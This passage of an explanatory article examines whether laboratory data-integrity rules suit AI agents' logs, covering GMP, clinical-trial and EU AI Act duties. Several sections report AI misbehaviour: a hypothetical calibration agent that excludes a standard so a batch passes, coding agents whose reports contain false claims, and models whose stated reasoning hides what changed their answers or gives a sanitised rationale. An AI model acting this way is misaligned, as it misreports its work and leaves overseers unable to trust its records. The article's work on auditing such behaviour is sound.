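Even careful reviewers can miss a pattern when they check AI outputs one at a time. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations by risk. The quality team approved each classification because it looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that every deviation from one packaging site had been rated medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile".

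The case is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but a calibration agent could have the same fault. If it tended to exclude a standard when a batch was about to fail, each exclusion might look defensible on its own. A reviewer would notice the pattern only by comparing exclusions with results across many batches, so the company would have to store both in a form that software can search.

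### Whether the ban will survive

Industry groups asked the EMA in February to allow generative AI in critical work under a risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had "no current regulatory position" on the points raised. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could focus on a model's effect on patients and products rather than on the type of model.

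The EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Its questions for experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), included whether human oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability, and whether current safeguards protect data integrity and allow audits. It also asked how a manufacturer could still audit a system that a cloud supplier controls, and whether some critical decisions should remain closed to generative AI whatever the safeguards.

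Drapeau says he reads the workshop as a sign that the EMA may relax the ban. If it does, a company would probably still need evidence about its agent's work, and the questions suggest this would include the agent's log.

### Clinical trials

The current international guideline on good clinical practice, the standard for clinical trials, is ICH E6(R3), which took effect in the EU in July 2025. ICH is the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. E6(R3) calls for complete source records with the five ALCOA qualities. Changes must be traceable without hiding the original entry, and nobody should disable the audit trail.

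Under the E6(R3) guideline, the sponsor, usually the company running the trial, has overall responsibility for it, and the investigator is responsible for the records at the trial site. If an agent copied blood-test results from patients' notes into the trial database, the investigator would answer for the site's records, and running the agent with logging turned off would be hard to reconcile with the guideline. E6(R3) does not ban generative models or set separate rules for agents.

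European regulators are preparing more specific guidance. The EMA minutes list an annex on computerised systems in clinical practice, with a mature draft expected in late 2026. They also mention proposals for ICH guidance on AI, but the European regulators intend to prioritise their own guidance.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act has explicit rules for logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate.

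Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and requires it to assign competent people to oversee the system. Other laws can require longer storage, as the American rules for batch records do.

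These duties do not apply yet. In May 2026, EU legislators provisionally agreed to delay them (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus*, 2026), and the change took effect on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products.

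Most laboratory agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Neither of the Act's lists names the manufacture of medicines, and the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. One list does include the regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, so software that interprets a patient's blood test might count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that the Commission has consulted on draft guidelines that explain the classification with examples from medical technology and pharmaceuticals. A generative model classified as high-risk is still allowed if it meets certain conditions.

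### Current and pending rules side by side

| Rule | Status | What it requires of an agent's record | Who is responsible | Generative models in critical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211.22(c), as applied to Purolea | In force | Review of specifications and procedures that an agent drafts, with no rule on logs | The company's quality unit | No ban |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | In force since 1997 | Secure, time-stamped audit trail if the log serves as a required record | The company and the people who sign | No ban, but the company must validate the system |
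| Revised Chapter 4 and Annex 11 | Drafts, with final texts due to the Commission in late 2026 | Data governance and controls on electronic records | The manufacturer | Covered in Annex 22 |
| Annex 22 | Draft, with publication expected in early 2027 | Records of human review and of each prediction, but no rule on tool calls | The manufacturer, with qualified staff | Not under the draft, which regulators are reconsidering |
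| ICH E6(R3) | In effect in the EU since July 2025 | Traceable changes and a working audit trail | Sponsor and investigator | No ban |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Provider and deployer | Allowed under conditions |

### Questions without an official answer

Regulators have not said whether an agent's session file counts as the original record of a test or only as supporting information. They also haven't specified whether the log must identify the model version and every subagent, or whether a company has to keep reasoning text that it cannot decrypt. They haven't said how much of a long log the second-person reviewer must read, or whether another model may do part of the reading.

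The British regulator's 2018 guidance on data integrity came before today's AI agents, and the regulator is still gathering information on AI more generally. In September 2026 it asked companies and researchers how they use AI to predict and assess the safety of medicines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

A European company with a specific plan can raise it with regulators before starting. The group behind the EMA minutes agreed to use information from scientific advice and the agency's Innovation Task Force to decide what guidance to write next, so questions about agent logs could influence what the guidance covers.

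## Are laboratory record rules the right test for AI agents?

Regulators have not written rules for AI agents' logs, so laboratories have to judge those logs by rules written for people. Some specialists think the rules fit well. Others object that the rules require too little information about why an agent made a choice, or that records matter less for software because anyone can run it again.

### The same principles with more evidence

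Sachin Bhandari, the consultant whose client's AI tool underrated deviations from one packaging site, makes the fullest case for keeping ALCOA+ as it is. In an interview for BGO Software's *Translating ALCOA+ for AI* (2026), he argues that the principles have lasted because they concern whether people can trust a record and reconstruct what happened, whatever technology produced it. He points to the move away from paper, when companies and regulators left the "contemporaneous" requirement unchanged and agreed that the time stamp in the audit trail would meet it.

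For AI, Bhandari would take each principle and ask what the company could now show an inspector. A file that once held only the line "root cause: equipment fault" would also hold the prompt, the model version, the time and the name of the analyst who accepted the conclusion. Henderson takes the same view in *Audit Trails, Data Integrity, and AI*, a guide for laboratory managers. The industry body ISPE has in effect adopted this view by building its guide to AI on its existing guides to records and data integrity.

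The calibration run supports them. An inspector could describe its faults without new vocabulary, because the report is incomplete without the missing 4.62 and overwriting results.csv destroyed an original record.

Bhandari's treatment of accuracy is less convincing. He expects accuracy to be the easiest principle to manage, because laboratories already accept analytical methods that are right within a stated tolerance. A tolerance works for a model that estimates a concentration or sorts thousands of deviations by risk, but not for a statement that the agent ran a test, which is either true or false. A company could decide how many such errors to accept, but each one would still be a false record. These errors are not rare. More than a third of the coding reports that Yang and colleagues checked had at least one false or unsupported claim.

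He also says that a company with the prompt, the version and the time stamp can reproduce the whole output. This is doubtful even for a single answer, and an agent's output also depends on every tool result it received. For an agent, the extra evidence has to include the full action log.

### What happened, but not why

Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, tested how much of an atomic force microscope's history they could recover from its saved files. This type of microscope scans a surface with a very fine tip. From about 118,000 time-stamped records from 2023 to 2026, they reconstructed 1,223 working sessions and found 359 points at which the tip or its calibration had probably changed.

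They could match only about 20% of the records to a particular material, though. The files did not show whether a person, a script or an agent had controlled a given measurement, or why anyone had chosen it. Kalinin and colleagues therefore propose a "Decision Trace", a record of the choices that determined each next step, linked to separate histories of the sample and the instrument.

Other groups want much the same thing. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes several agents running an experiment under one scientist's general guidance, with logs meant to show who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) calls for recording the model's version and exact input, the decision rule and the action that followed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)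 recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected. Bhandari partly agrees, because he would add "decision integrity" to ALCOA+.

The existing rules already require some reasons to be recorded. GLP laboratories must give one for every changed entry, and drug manufacturers must justify deviations and any test result they set aside. The NIH's definition of a notebook covers "mental activity" as well as physical work. But the regulations mostly require a reason when somebody departs from a written procedure, on the assumption that the procedure has settled the ordinary choices. An analyst following a validated method makes few choices, but an agent that writes a new script for each calibration makes dozens, and none of them counts as a departure if the procedure is loose.

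The gap is therefore real, but a company could close much of it with a stricter procedure, without any new principle. The rest of the gap is in exploratory research, where nobody can write the procedure in advance, and this is the kind of work Kalinin and colleagues were writing about.

### What a stated reason is worth

A log of an AI agent's reasons helps only if it records the real ones. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Reasoning Revolution* gives a hopeful example. Its author came across a puzzling database entry, searched old conversations with an AI and found the whole chain of decisions, including the author's own reasoning from months before. Those conversations are good evidence of what the author was thinking, but weaker evidence of what influenced the model.

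In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

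In 2026, the replay tests by Gunsilius and colleagues likewise caught an agent favouring significant results after it had tried not to.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains why nobody can reliably work out an agent's reasons after the fact. Suppose a database stops responding, and in two separate runs an agent checks the listener, the program that accepts connections. It does so in one run because it is working through every layer of the system from the top, and in the other because it has recognised a code in the error message. The saved files could look identical, so a later reader could not tell the routine sweep from the good diagnosis. The paper concludes that the software has to record the reason as the agent works.

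A reason that an agent records promptly is contemporaneous, but it may not be the real reason. Ding and colleagues point out in their August 2026 survey of research agents that an agent may log a sanitised rationale while acting on a different internal state.

Laboratories have never relied on an analyst's sincerity, however. The judge in the Barr case wanted evidence of a laboratory mistake, not just the analyst's belief that there had been one. A laboratory can likewise test the reason an agent gives. If the calibration agent had written, before fitting anything, that the 6 µg/mL reading looked like a pipetting error, the laboratory could have checked the preparation record.

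The laboratory could also rerun the agent with one change to the prompt, making 4.8 µg/mL the highest permitted concentration instead of the lowest. The five-standard result of 4.62 would then pass, and the four-standard result of 4.97 would fail. An agent that dropped the standard because of its odd reading should still drop it. If, over many runs, the agent drops the standard mainly when that helps the batch pass, the laboratory should not believe the reason it gave.

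### Running the work again

Someone who can regenerate a result does not have to trust the person or agent who recorded it. *Reproduction, Not Generation*, a blog post by the company K-Dense, argues on these grounds that AI should focus on repeating published findings, a task in which it is "trustworthy almost by definition". The post cites a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which Claude Code reproduced 78% of a set of papers.

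Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, applies the idea to agents' logs in *Reproducible agent trajectory*, which proposes two tests. Repeating every logged edit from the starting version must give exactly the files the agent saved, and rerunning every command must reproduce the logged output byte for byte. He argues that a log that fails may not be a faithful account of what happened.

In some fields, an independent check can nearly replace the record of how a result was produced. Ding and colleagues rank types of research by how strong an independent check they allow, with mathematical proof at the top. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how many failed attempts came before it, so nobody needs the mathematician's notebook to know whether the proof is valid. Software that people can test ranks next, followed by physical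 measurements, and most work by language-model agents ranks lower still. Bench work is also harder to check because a test may use up the sample.

Agents are also hard to run twice. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, lists four obstacles:

- The model samples its words at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently.
- Outside services change between runs.
- The networks that deliver web content add details of their own to each reply.
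- The computer the agent runs on introduces small variations.

Monperrus's second test would therefore fail many honest logs. A command that prints the current time cannot give the same output twice.

A successful rerun can also mislead. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Tisha Chawla and Susheem Koul describe an agent that fails to convert dollars into shares when a customer asks it to sell $1,000 of stock. An engineer then sends the same prompt to the same model repeatedly, and it works every time. The engineer has learned little about the run that did the damage and can't tell whether the error will affect the next customer.

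*RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the central claims of published machine-learning papers, and graded them on evidence from the runs rather than on their own reports. The best success rate was 41% when the researchers had released their code, data and trained models, and 15% when the agents had to rebuild the method from the paper. Some of the failures were the agents' own, since they left most of their computing budget unused. The results therefore show that a failed rerun is often hard to interpret, not that the papers were wrong.

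Ding and colleagues give a less favourable reading of what appears to be the study behind the 78% figure. They say agents did well at establishing that files and scripts existed but struggled to establish whether the reproduced result was correct.

Their survey also describes a problem that rerunning a study cannot solve. Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for human respondents, and audits found that the simulated effects were in the right direction but systematically too large. Anyone who reran such a study would get the same inflated effects.

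A laboratory can avoid the randomness by replaying a run, which means feeding the recorded model replies and tool outputs back through the software. But a replay is only as accurate as the record behind it. Ding and colleagues warn that provenance, the record of how a result came about, does not guarantee that the recorded run is the one that took place. A manual edit, or a tool call made outside the harness, does not appear in that record. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that replay shows what repeated but not what information supported the output.

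Rerunning therefore tests a method, but it can't show how many times somebody tried, who approved the choice or what the agent did to the outside world. It also depends on good records. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, accepts this and treats the run itself as the thing to reproduce, including its plan, tool calls, versions and human approvals. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends that researchers repeat runs whose results vary, report the spread and state what nobody can reproduce.

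The most ambitious proposal, in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), is to replace the research article with an executable package containing the code, the evidence and a map of every path tried, including dead ends. In the paper's tests, giving agents these packages raised their success rate at reproducing published work from 57.4% to 64.4%. K-Dense's own research assistant also keeps records, in both a log and a notebook, rather than relying on rerunning alone.

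### A company that falsified its records

Any comparison with laboratory rules should allow for how often people break them. Henderson cites an analysis that found data integrity problems in 61% of the FDA's warning letters in 2021. That figure includes carelessness, and the letters go to companies with serious violations, so it does not show how common falsification is. But inspectors do find deliberate acts. For example, Brennan's *Data Integrity* (2018) reports that American and British regulators had cited attempts to dispose of data or enter it again.

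Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic medicines, is among the best-documented cases. It sold drugs in the United States, so it had to follow the full CGMP rules. In May 2013, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay a total of $500 million.

The false statements concerned stability tests, which show how long a medicine keeps. The subsidiary admitted that reports filed in 2006 and 2007 gave the wrong dates for some tests. Staff had done these tests weeks or months later than reported. They had also done tests that were due months apart on the same day or within a few days of each other. The company did not disclose that samples awaiting testing had sat in a refrigerator for unknown periods. Cold slows decay, so these samples could look more stable than the drug on a pharmacy shelf.

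Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, exposed the fraud by taking his evidence to the FDA in 2005. Inspections in 2006 and 2008 found incomplete testing records and an inadequate stability programme. The records mattered because inspectors could compare them with what the company had reported. But the rules did not prevent the fraud, and the guilty plea came nearly eight years after Thakur went to the FDA.

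MHRA does not expect its rules to catch everything. It tells companies that they need not routinely check data forensically, and it relies on periodic audits and a healthy working culture. It also warns against underestimating the effect of performance targets and senior managers' behaviour.

In the Ranbaxy fraud, staff would have found it harder to invent dates if software had run the tests and stamped the times in an action log. The log would have shown nothing about the refrigerator unless a sensor had recorded when samples went in and out.

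The log also protects a company from its agent better than it protects the public from the company. Whoever owns the harness can turn off logging or withhold a session, and at Ranbaxy the company itself made the false statements. Storing a fingerprint of the log outside the company would limit later changes, but the company could still choose which sessions to record. Software also doesn't replace a whistleblower like Thakur. If agents take over work that a team used to do, fewer employees will know how the tests were really done and be able to tell a regulator. This is a guess, but it is a reason to keep at least one person close enough to the work to notice false records.

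### How much record a task deserves

Few tasks need all the records that a drug company keeps. In *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on its inspectors' blog, MHRA says that effort should match how the data will be used and how they are produced. Data used to decide whether to release a batch need more effort because of their use. On how data are produced, the 2018 guidance contrasts simple, well-defined tasks with complex, inconsistent processes that have open-ended and subjective outcomes. A pH meter is simple enough that it may need only calibration, while an agent free to write its own analysis is a process of the second kind.

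MHRA allows lighter controls when the data matter less and nobody can amend them without high-level access or specialist knowledge. An agent's session file in an ordinary folder fails the second condition, even for a trivial task. Copying the log to storage that neither the agent nor the user can change would meet it, so a laboratory that puts a little effort into protecting its logs can justify checking them less.

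Storing text files costs little, but a person can need hours to review the full log of one session. A laboratory can therefore keep logs of almost everything and vary how much people read. Privacy is the main exception, since a log may contain patients' details that the laboratory should not keep longer than necessary.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a four-level scale for protecting the log: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. The paper weighs each level against the time and computing needed to verify the record. The table suggests how a research organisation might apply the scale.

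| Task given to the agent | Cost of a wrong record | Protection for the log | Who reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a seminar timetable | Someone goes to the wrong room | None beyond the default | Nobody |
| Quick fit to see whether an experiment is worth repeating | A wasted week | Append-only, with every output file kept | The researcher, if the result looks odd |
| Analysis for a publication | A retraction | Hash-chained, with the last fingerprint held outside the group | A colleague, who reads every fit and exclusion |
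| Calibration used to release a batch | Patients receive a substandard drug | Signed by the logging system, with every session registered | A second-person reviewer, before release |

Europe's draft Annex 22 would keep the agent out of the last row. A laboratory should use judgement in applying the other rows. Peter Baker, a quality consultant, told a conference of drug manufacturers in 2025 that "a data integrity checklist is not a risk assessment", according to GMP Publishing's *Advancing data integrity*. A timetable that sets when a nurse gives an infusion, for example, belongs near the bottom of the table.

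A laboratory can make the assessment concrete by asking what it will later have to prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes deciding, before anyone checks a claim, what it covers, which records it rests on, who writes them and how the verdict will be reached. If the claim is that the agent never excluded a standard without approval, the laboratory needs a record of every exclusion and every approval. Without both, the verdict should be that nobody can tell whether the claim is true. The method is untested, but a laboratory using it would find out which records are missing while it could still start keeping them.

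A task can also become more important after it is done. A researcher may ask for a quick fit on Monday and find on Friday that it is the only measurement of a sample that has since degraded. The researcher can then read the log more closely, but can't protect it after the fact or recover output that the script never saved. The laboratory therefore has to protect records according to the most important use the data might plausibly have, but can wait to decide how closely to read them until somebody wants to rely on the result.
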